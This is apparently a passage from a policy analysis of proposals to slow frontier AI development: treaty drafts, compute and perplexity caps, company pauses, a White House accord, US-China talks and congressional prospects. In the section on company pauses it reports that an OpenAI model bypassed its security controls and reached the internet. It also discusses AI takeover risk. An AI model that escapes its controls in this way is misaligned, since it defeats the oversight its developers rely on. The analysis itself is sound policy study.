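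Some critics who share MIRI's fears object to the timing. In the discussion of the draft, one of them argued for continuing to scale up to the most capable AI that people can confidently control, and then using it for safety research. The critic thought banning AI research would slow work on alignment badly, and that drafters who ask only for time overlook the other inputs, such as computing power, money and clever assistants. In the simplest terms,

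safety progress = T × r

where T is the length of the pause in years and r is how fast the research goes. Twenty years at today's speed would be worth the same as two years with AI assistants that made researchers ten times faster. The second plan is much easier to sustain politically. It also depends on assistants that are capable enough to help with the hardest problems and still safe enough to trust, and MIRI doubts that such a system is possible. A defender of the draft suggested that the supervising body could simply give safety researchers more compute whenever an independent panel agreed that they needed it. The text already allows exemptions, so this would be a modest change, though either great power could block it.

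The same critic reported running several wargames of a long global halt in which the regime often broke down. Another participant asked how. Without the details, it's hard to know whether the breakdowns came from a weakness in the treaty or from the players' expectations.

Scher and colleagues think governments should start early because chips will spread, supply chains will become less concentrated and AI may begin to speed up its own development. The evidence on chips and algorithms supports them. In the published version, they wrote that they believed their proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. A government that waited for better safety tools would probably need a lower cap and more inspectors to enforce it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much better the tools would be, which nobody can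 estimate.

### What the companies offered instead

By the autumn of 2026 the leading companies were also talking about slowing down. In September, Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed its security controls and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

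These pauses show that a company can stop a large project when it wants to, but they are short compared with the delays the draft treaties would cause. Based on the estimates in the previous section, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would need about three and a half years to reach the level of Grok 4, roughly 30 times as long as Anthropic's delay.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also set out principles for American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the main provisions:

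- companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally;
- independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it if it was unsafe;
- evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's;
- companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful model to develop its successor;
- they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

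No item on this list limits training compute. Amodei's plan is closest to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, because both would let a developer continue until tests found too much risk. His plan is national, so it avoids having American and Chinese institutes judge each other's models, but it would not bind a Chinese company. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that decision to Anthropic.

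*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by a critic who writes as thezvi, objects to the strategy behind the plan. Anthropic hopes that competitors will copy its safety practices, but to set an example at the frontier it has to race towards superintelligence itself, which pushes them to race too. If even the best practices are far from adequate, as the critic believes, spreading them does not justify the added racing. Supporters of a binding cap make the same complaint about every voluntary scheme, and it applies whether or not the company is sincere.

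OpenAI came nearer to a cap. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, endorsed the idea. Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

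perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. If the model always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

Unlike a FLOP cap, a perplexity limit would not need lowering every year to keep up with better algorithms, because a developer who had them would reach it sooner and have to stop sooner. But nobody can measure a model's perplexity before training it, and the score depends on which text is used to test it. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and much of the recent progress has come that way. Pachocki would also use other measurements. He gave no starting figure or date.

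Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable, which includes training, experiments and producing training data. Companies would log what all their chips were doing, publish the breakdown and have an independent auditor check it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think that is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something stronger.

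Larsen and Dean's scheme also caps compute, but very differently from the treaties. A company with a site the size of Colossus 2 could devote 225,000 chips to the permitted work. Running at half speed, those chips could train a model as large as Grok 4 in under two months, and would pass MIRI's limit in two and a half hours. If the company doubled its chips, its allowance would double too. Larsen and Dean admit that it is hard to say which work counts as improving capabilities, whereas an inspector who counts FLOP doesn't need to know what the compute is for. Their scheme would still help a future treaty, since auditors would already know how to check a company's records.

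ptd (2026) makes a smaller request in the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asking companies to give a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The writer calls this commitment obviously insufficient but thinks it could set a precedent.

### The accord, the dialogue and Congress

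The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed in September 2026, does not require any company to cap its compute. A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examines the wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

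US law allows CFIUS to accept an agreement only if it is effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Some of the treaty drafts would fail this test. Miotti and Wasil's draft is binding, but no outsider could verify compliance. MIRI's draft has detailed verification provisions, but its council could not penalise either founding member without that member's consent.

The agreement between the United States and China goes further in one sense, because it involves the two governments that every serious compute treaty needs. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Before the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing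 advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the summit that the two leaders had agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it quotes no compute limit either.

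These steps resemble the start of MIRI's staged path, where the two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. The incident channel is close to the hotline in Miotti and Wasil's treaty. But incident alerts come after something has gone wrong, while MIRI's second stage would have each side warn the other before a very large training run. Neither government has publicly offered to give such warnings. Business Standard reported that the two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

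Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", which limits what a system can do, and Common Dreams's coverage mentions no compute threshold. The bill would therefore face the same difficulty as ControlAI's prohibitions, because officials would have to recognise such a system before it was finished.

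The midterm elections in November made some kind of AI law more likely. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, making companies report incidents and tightening export controls on chips. He thinks the export controls would strengthen the American position if the United States ever wanted a treaty with China. They would also worsen the chip dispute already straining relations between the two countries.

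The US Constitution is a further obstacle to a treaty, because only the president can make one and two-thirds of the senators present must approve it (67 if all of them vote). With enough votes, Congress could cap training runs in the United States over Trump's objection, but it could not make him negotiate the same cap with China.
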